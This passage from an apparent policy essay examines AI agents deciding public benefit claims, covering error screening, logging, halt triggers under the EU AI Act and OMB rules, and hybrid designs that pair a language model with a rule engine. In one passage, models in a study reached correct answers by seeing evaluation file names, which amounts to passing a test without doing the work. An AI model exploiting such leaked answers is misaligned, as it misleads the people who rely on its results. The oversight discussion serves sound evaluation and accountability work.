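The second screen requires reading 19,900 more files than the first to find 300 more people, or about 66 files for each additional person. Even a full review would miss some people, because reviewers make mistakes too.

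The 400 people whom the first screen misses are unlikely to be random. If the screen relies on reruns, it will tend to miss repeatable errors. If it uses another model, it will miss the errors that both models make. Errors affecting a whole group of claimants could therefore go uncorrected. To check for this, the agency should also review a random sample of the 88,600 files the screen passed. If the screen works as expected, a sample of 1,000 should contain four or five errors. Finding 20 would mean that the screen had missed far more than 400.

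It makes sense to review the refusals first. If the agent refused 20,000 claims, and half of its 2,000 errors were wrongful refusals, then 1,000 of those refusals are wrong. Reviewing all of them would take about 3,300 hours, or two people for a year, and wouldn't depend on a screen. That much work seems justified to restore income to 1,000 people, but they shouldn't have to wait a year, so the agency could use the screen to decide which refusals to read first.

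Copying CMS's shortcut would cost much more here than it did for CMS. Reinstating whole households covered a few extra parents for each group of children, while approving all 20,000 refused claims would pay 19,000 people who didn't qualify along with the 1,000 who did. The shortcut is easier to defend if the agent was cutting off existing benefits, because the agency can restore the payments until someone has reviewed the file.

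An agency could also write to everyone and invite them to ask for a review. This is cheap and worth doing as well, but it shifts the work to claimants. Many people in Michigan never saw the agency's letters, and those who struggle most with official letters may be the ones the agent misread.

### Logs and old model versions

An agency can search for the people harmed by an error only if it stored the necessary data when it made the decisions. For example, if an agent mixed up two dates on a redesigned form, the agency can't find everyone affected unless it recorded which version of the form each claimant's employer used.

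The Government of Canada recommends logging which tools an agent used, what it did, who approved it and the key inputs and outputs. For each use of a tool, the log should contain the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of details the agent entered, but the details themselves only when oversight, security or program integrity requires them. This protects privacy, but it could leave a serious gap in casework. If an agent searched for wages in the wrong year, a reviewer couldn't see the mistake in a log that contains only "date range". Benefit decisions seem to clearly justify using the exception and logging the actual dates.

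The log should also identify the exact prompt and model version, and include the documents as the agent received them. The agency could then list every decision made under a faulty prompt, or compare error rates before and after a suspected model change.

Keeping the old model is useful but less important. An agency can run a disputed claim through it 20 times to learn whether the error was a one-off or probably affected similar claims. An agency that rents its model may not be able to keep it, but one that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep a copy for as long as appeals last.

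American records law doesn't guarantee that a federal agency will keep any of this. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that guidance from August tells agencies to keep AI results they rely on in decisions. But the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* also contains several exceptions. Storing an audit trail of what people did in an AI system doesn't by itself make it a federal record, though using it in an investigation does. An agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create another record, as soon as the later one exists. Unmodified commercial models such as ChatGPT aren't records.

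Deleting an agent's working notes once the refusal letter is in the file would be risky, because the National Archives also requires agencies' policies to protect the legal and financial rights of the people affected. An agency might still read the guidance as allowing it, since each agency decides what counts as a record. The safest course is to set a retention period before launch that lasts at least as long as a claimant can appeal or the agency can reopen the case.

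### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a halt trigger. It classes as high-risk systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 of the text adopted in 2024 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires an agency using the system to monitor it, and to suspend it and tell the supplier and the regulator if the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, though Michigan's findings took years to correct.

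None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for benefit systems, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Systems intended for public authorities and already in service by then have until August 2, 2030, unless their design changes significantly first. An agency that launches an agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. The amending law has no rule on whether a new model version or a rewritten prompt counts as a significant change, and the answer may decide which deadline applies to an agent.

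In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) set the current policy on federal agencies' use of AI in an April 2025 memorandum. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it decides claims for critical federal benefits, even if a person oversees it. A tool that only summarises files might fall outside the definition.

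Agencies must monitor high-impact AI so that they can detect changes to the system after launch, with periodic human review "where feasible". They must also provide a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". If an agency doesn't follow the required practices, it must stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer can also waive individual requirements.

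OMB sets no error rate at which an agency must stop. The duty to stop depends on whether the agency follows the practices, so an agency that tests, monitors and documents an agent properly must still judge for itself how many wrong refusals are too many. The memorandum also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. It would therefore not cover a program like Michigan's, even if a federal agency ran it, or most of the software behind the Medicaid errors.

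Medicaid law allowed CMS to halt those removals. CMS could threaten states with civil penalties and the loss of their extra pandemic funding, and it had to show only that eligible people were losing coverage, not that a computer was at fault. It rarely had to go further than the threat. By April 2024 it had taken formal action to recover money from only one state, over missing data reports. The same approach would work for a language-model agent, because a benefit program's rules apply whatever software the agency uses. But the regulator must be able to detect the errors, and in this case the fault had gone undetected for years.

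## Letting the agent read the file and the rule engine decide

An agent is hard to audit and repair partly because one model both reads the file and decides the claim. An agency can split those jobs, so that a language model reads the documents or helps write the rules, and a rule engine makes the decision. The agency can then use most of the old controls on the decision, but it still has to make sure the engine has the right facts and rules.

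Some governments turn laws into software, a practice its supporters call "rules as code". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces it to a New Zealand program that began in 2018. French officials have since coded parts of their tax law, and New South Wales has coded its rules on community gaming. Most such projects are still pilots, and they focus on prescriptive rules, such as those for benefit eligibility and tax calculation.

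### One claim, step by step

The example is again the woman who quit her job after her mother's stroke. The rule refuses benefits to anyone who quit, unless they left to care for a sick relative and nobody else could have provided the care. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues 13 ways to combine models with rules. In one, a model drafts rules for the engine (steps 1 to 3 below), and in another, a model reads documents for it (steps 4 to 7).

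| Step | Who does it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft the rule from the law | Model | It omits the condition about other carers. |
| 2. Test the draft | Software, using experts' test cases | No test case involves another carer. |
| 3. Adopt the rule | A person | The draft looks right, so she approves it. |
| 4. Extract the facts from the file | Model | It overlooks the stroke. |
| 5. Check the model's quotations | Software | The quotation is genuine but doesn't support the fact. |
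| 6. Ask about missing facts | Engine and model | The model misinterprets the claimant's reply. |
| 7. Decide | Rule engine | It applies a wrong rule, or a right rule to wrong facts. |

An agency can use a model only to read the file, with its programmers writing the rule, or only to draft the rule, with claimants filling in an ordinary form.

In step 4, the model reports that a relative was ill and copies the words "my mother had a stroke". In step 5, software confirms that those words appear in the file, which prevents the model from inventing the stroke. But the check would also pass if the stroke had happened ten years before she quit. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible misreading can get through, and suggest a second reader or a cross-check. A strict check can also reject correct readings. In their test, a small open model that was bad at quoting extracted 45 percent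 of values correctly with the check and 60 percent without it.

The file doesn't mention another carer, so the engine records that fact as unknown and triggers a request for it. If the claimant replies that her brother lives nearby but works nights, the model has to turn that answer into a yes or no. This may be the hardest part of the claim, and the engine can't help with it.

### What the engine adds to the model's accuracy

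Simpson and colleagues have built and sell a system of this kind. A language model drafts the rules, and experts write test cases that the rules must pass. The rule engine that applies them is a constraint solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Their company is piloting the system in British immigration work, where it prepares evaluations for solicitors, who make the decisions.

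The engine got all 20 of the hard insurance cases described earlier right, while the four model configurations got between 18 and 20. Three of the four made the same mistake, approving a claim that fell into a gap between two clauses. With so few cases, the difference between 18 and 20 could easily be due to chance.

The engine also had an easier task than it would in an agency, because it received the facts in labelled fields and ran reference rules that, according to the researchers, no language model had written. Its perfect score therefore doesn't measure how well a language model reads files or drafts rules. The first author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the expected answers, and no insurance professional checked them.

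LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, provided a more realistic test. For nine tasks, the researchers' software used a language model to draft the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each case and extracted the facts, and the rule engine decided the case.

| System | Correct answers out of 949 |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 reads, engine decides | 900 (94.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 879 (92.6%) |
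| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 (91.8%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 (62.7%) |

GPT-5.4 scored low mostly because of the misleading worked examples described earlier. The Claude models are a fairer comparison, and the engine beat them by only two to three percentage points.

Much of that lead comes from three tasks that the researchers chose because each combines several conditions. One is to decide whether evidence is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. The combined system got 45 of 47 hearsay cases right, while Sonnet alone got 35. The researchers had seen the test cases for these three tasks while refining their instructions. On the other six tasks, which they drew at random, the lead over each Claude model could be due to chance.

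The engine also helped less when the model was better at the task. In a larger set of hearsay cases, it raised Sonnet's accuracy from 76.6 to 90.4 percent but raised Opus 4.7's only from 83.0 to 86.2 percent. Of the combined system's 49 errors, 46 came from the six random tasks. Most of those tasks involve classifying a single clause or text, so the result depends almost entirely on how the model reads it.

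Handschuh and colleagues found a larger benefit when there were many rules to apply. They simulated interviews governed by fixed rules and compared a model that had the rules in its prompt with a model working alongside their own engine, FrameX. With up to 48 questions per interview, the model alone was about as accurate as the combined system. At 64 questions, the model alone got 39 of 60 interviews right, while the combined system made no errors in 770 runs. But on a simple review of five documents, the model alone was right every time and cost less than half as much.

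Accuracy is therefore a good reason to add a rule engine when the rules are long, but a weak one when they are short and the model is strong. The stronger reason is that an agency can test, inspect and preserve the engine's rules.

### Consistent rules can be wrong

Simpson and colleagues' engine scored 100 percent on the 225 cases in their main benchmark, which measures whether the engine agrees with the researchers' encoded rules. The engine runs those same rules, so if the researchers had encoded one wrongly, the engine would have applied it wrongly and still scored 100 percent. An immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship cases and validated the team's encoding of the law, which gives those rules some extra support, though she works for the company too. The researchers say that they guarantee only that the engine follows its rules, and that nobody independent has reviewed the rules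 their system generates.

For *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) wrote a program that decides whether a South Korean company legally counts as small or medium-sized, then had language models write their own versions. He compared all the programs with 10,901 statements companies had made in annual reports about their status.

When given the right legal provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that agreed with Bae's program 98.9 percent of the time, so the model would have looked almost perfect if he had graded it only against his own reading of the law. But its programs agreed with the companies only 89.0 percent of the time, about the same as Bae's own program, which agreed with them 89.1 percent of the time.

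The companies' statements aren't a perfect standard, because some companies may have misreported their status. In a sample of 60 disagreements, Bae attributed about a third to ownership rules that his program left out. Still, the comparison showed that the program lacked a provision letting companies that had qualified under an old law keep their status until March 2018. Grading against the program itself could not have revealed this omission. Adding the provision and a related limit raised agreement by about five percentage points in the three years when the provision mattered most. An agency that overlooked it would have misjudged companies for the same reason year after year.

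It is also unclear whether the same provision denies those companies a further three-year grace period after March 2018. The two readings lead to different answers for 189 of the statements, of which 130 fit the reading Bae had chosen and 59 fit the other. He found no court or ministry decision on the question. An agency has to choose one reading before it can run the program, and the engine will then apply that choice to everyone.

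When a model drafts the rule, it may make such a choice without anyone noticing. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into logical rules. Even drafts with very similar structures often decided cases differently. The models split evenly on whether the AI Act bans police from using AI to categorise people by race from biometric data, which legal commentators also disagree about.

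Vernie and Grabmair used a solver to find every combination of facts on which two drafts gave different answers, then had a model describe some of those cases in plain language for a lawyer. This would be a good way for an agency to find out what it is about to decide, though the method can't reveal a mistake that all the drafts share.

### From policy manuals to working code

Early attempts to have models write benefit rules went badly. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments at Georgetown University on food aid and Medicaid policy in seven American states. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) places the work between June 2024 and February 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model.

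The team first asked chatbots about eligibility. The chatbots did worse when asked for all the criteria at once than when asked for one at a time. The team then gave GPT-4o the official policy documents, and its summaries were generally accurate but often incomplete.

In the third experiment, GPT-4o filled in a rule template the team had prepared by hand. Without the policy documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right in any state, but it got all of the citizenship and work requirements right, which vary less between states. Supplying the documents helped a lot. Without the template, its output changed too much with the wording of the prompt to be reliable.

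Finally, the team had GPT-4o write eligibility software in three ways.

| Design | Output | Did the code run? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy excerpt and a simple prompt | Incorrect | Yes, but unstably |
| Policy excerpt and detailed instructions | Partly correct | Yes, with improvement |
| Excerpt turned into a summary, then into logic, then into code | Incorrect | No |

When the work was split into stages, mistakes at one stage carried over to the next. The Digital Benefits Network concluded that people need to check each stage, and that models should assist experts and developers instead of replacing them.

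*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) uses generated code to run an eligibility interview. Its benchmark, BeNYfits, covers 82 benefits and other opportunities in New York City. GPT-4o writes a short program for each one. The program starts with no facts about the applicant and stops at the first fact it needs, such as age. A model asks for that fact and records the answer, and then the program runs again. This repeats until the program can determine eligibility.

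The researchers scored each system from 0 to 100 on F1, which combines the share of eligible cases the system found with the share of its "eligible" answers that were correct. The best version of their system scored 55.6, while models working without generated programs scored at most 42.2. That version also asked about 30 percent fewer questions than the strongest of those models. Random guessing scored 36.3. On a set of simulated households meant to resemble real ones, the system missed a third of the eligible cases, and 44 percent of its "eligible" answers were wrong.

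A mistake in a generated program affected every later conversation that used it, as a faulty rule in an old benefits system would. The programs also couldn't handle the answer "I don't know". Toles and colleagues advise against letting AI make the final determination.

Newer models write much better code, at least from clear instructions. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn American tax forms into programs, with one function for each box. They ran the programs on sample returns that gave the correct value for every box, so a model could find and rewrite the wrong functions. They then tested the programs on returns that accountants had written and the models had never seen.

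| Model | Returns correct, answering directly with web search | Returns correct, first program | Returns correct, best repaired program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

This is strong evidence for having a model write a program once rather than work out every case itself. The comparison isn't exact, since the percentages suggest the researchers scored the direct answers on about 50 returns and the programs on about 40. Tax forms are also an easy starting point, because officials have already broken the law into small steps and explained each one to ordinary taxpayers, while benefit policy is often scattered across long manuals and web pages.

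An agency could borrow the method by writing test cases that give the correct finding at each step as well as the correct outcome. For the claim about the stroke, a case would state whether the mother was ill, whether the claimant left to care for her, and whether someone else could have done so. A failed test would point to the faulty part of the rule.

The agency should also keep some test cases hidden from the model that drafts the rules. Bae discarded his first round of results after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, a model that had received no legal text gave the correct revenue limit every time. After he isolated the model from the project files, it gave the correct limit only 60 percent of the time.

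### Which controls come back

For the decision step, the agency regains nearly everything that made rule engines easy to control. It can run thousands of test cases overnight and expect the same answers each time. If it stores the facts the model extracted, it can reproduce any decision years later, even if the vendor has withdrawn the model. Programmers can find and correct a faulty line, which is much safer than rewriting a prompt.

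The agency can also find the people affected by a faulty rule much more easily. Suppose the adopted rule wrongly refuses everyone who left work to care for a parent. The agency can correct it, run the stored facts of all 100,000 past claims through the engine again and list every decision that changes. Reviewers could need more than a year to find the people affected by an agent's unexplained errors.

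A wrongly drafted rule again produces the same error in every case it covers, and it can do the kind of damage that Michigan's program did. But audits and halt triggers catch this kind of error best, provided the auditors compare decisions with the law.

The reading step is still as unpredictable as the model. Suppose a decision depends on five facts, and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. All five would be right in about 95 percent of claims (0.99⁵). The engine would decide the other 5 percent using at least one wrong fact, although not every wrong fact would change the result.

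Most of these misreadings may be isolated, but some will recur across files. Either kind can cause a search for victims to miss people. If 10,000 people left work to care for a parent and the model missed this in 3 percent of their files, a search of the stored facts would overlook 300 of them.

A silent update to the model that reads the documents can still affect decisions, because it can change the facts the model passes to the rule engine. This is so even though, as Simpson and colleagues correctly stress, updates to language models don't alter rules the engine has already compiled. The agency therefore needs reference cases made from real documents, alongside those that test the rules.

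These checks are at least easier to score than an agent's reasoning. Two auditors are more likely to agree on whether a letter gives March 3 as the last day of work than on whether a refusal is well reasoned. A sample of 150 claims with five facts each also gives them 750 readings to check.

### Decisions that depend on judgement

The main objection to this design is that much casework depends on judgement that nobody can write down as rules. An adjudicator may have to decide why someone really left a job, and an asylum caseworker may have to decide whether an account of persecution is credible. Two people can describe the same events in similar words, and a good caseworker may rightly believe only one of them.

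Bae gives an example from German hospitals, which must perform a minimum number of certain procedures to be entitled to carry them out. Insurers can challenge a hospital's entitlement if they have "justified substantial doubts", and no formula determines when doubts are substantial. Among hospital sites below the minimum, the share that kept their entitlement rose from 34 to 64 percent within four years of decisions. A program that checked only the number of procedures would have got many of those cases wrong.

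Supporters of the combined design can reply that the engine should decide only the clear cases and pass the rest to people. Handschuh and colleagues describe such a design, in which the engine answers yes, no or unknown, and a person takes over the unknowns. They warn against using the model's own confidence to choose which cases to pass on. But engines may leave many cases undecided. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models translated legal text into logic for a solver, which then classed far more cases as lacking enough information than the models did themselves.

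This arrangement works well as long as the agency can tell which questions require judgement. The risk is that the model's judgement gets recorded as a fact. If a rule depends on whether the claimant "had good cause to quit", the model has to answer that from the file, and the engine merely repeats the model's conclusion. The decision would then be fully traceable, but its most important part would have come from the model.

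Michigan made a similar mistake without a language model. Its law required intent to deceive, but the agency replaced the judgement about intent with a multiple-choice questionnaire. An agency can avoid this by limiting the model to facts that a document can establish, such as the date of the stroke or where the brother lives, and having a person decide whether the brother could have provided the care.

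If an agency receives 500 claims a day and 30 percent need judgement, people have to decide 150 of them, which takes about 20 caseworkers at an hour per claim. These caseworkers would also stay in practice and could take over the most urgent claims during a halt. But an agency that has counted on saving their salaries will be tempted to turn more of the questions they decide into boxes for the model to fill in.
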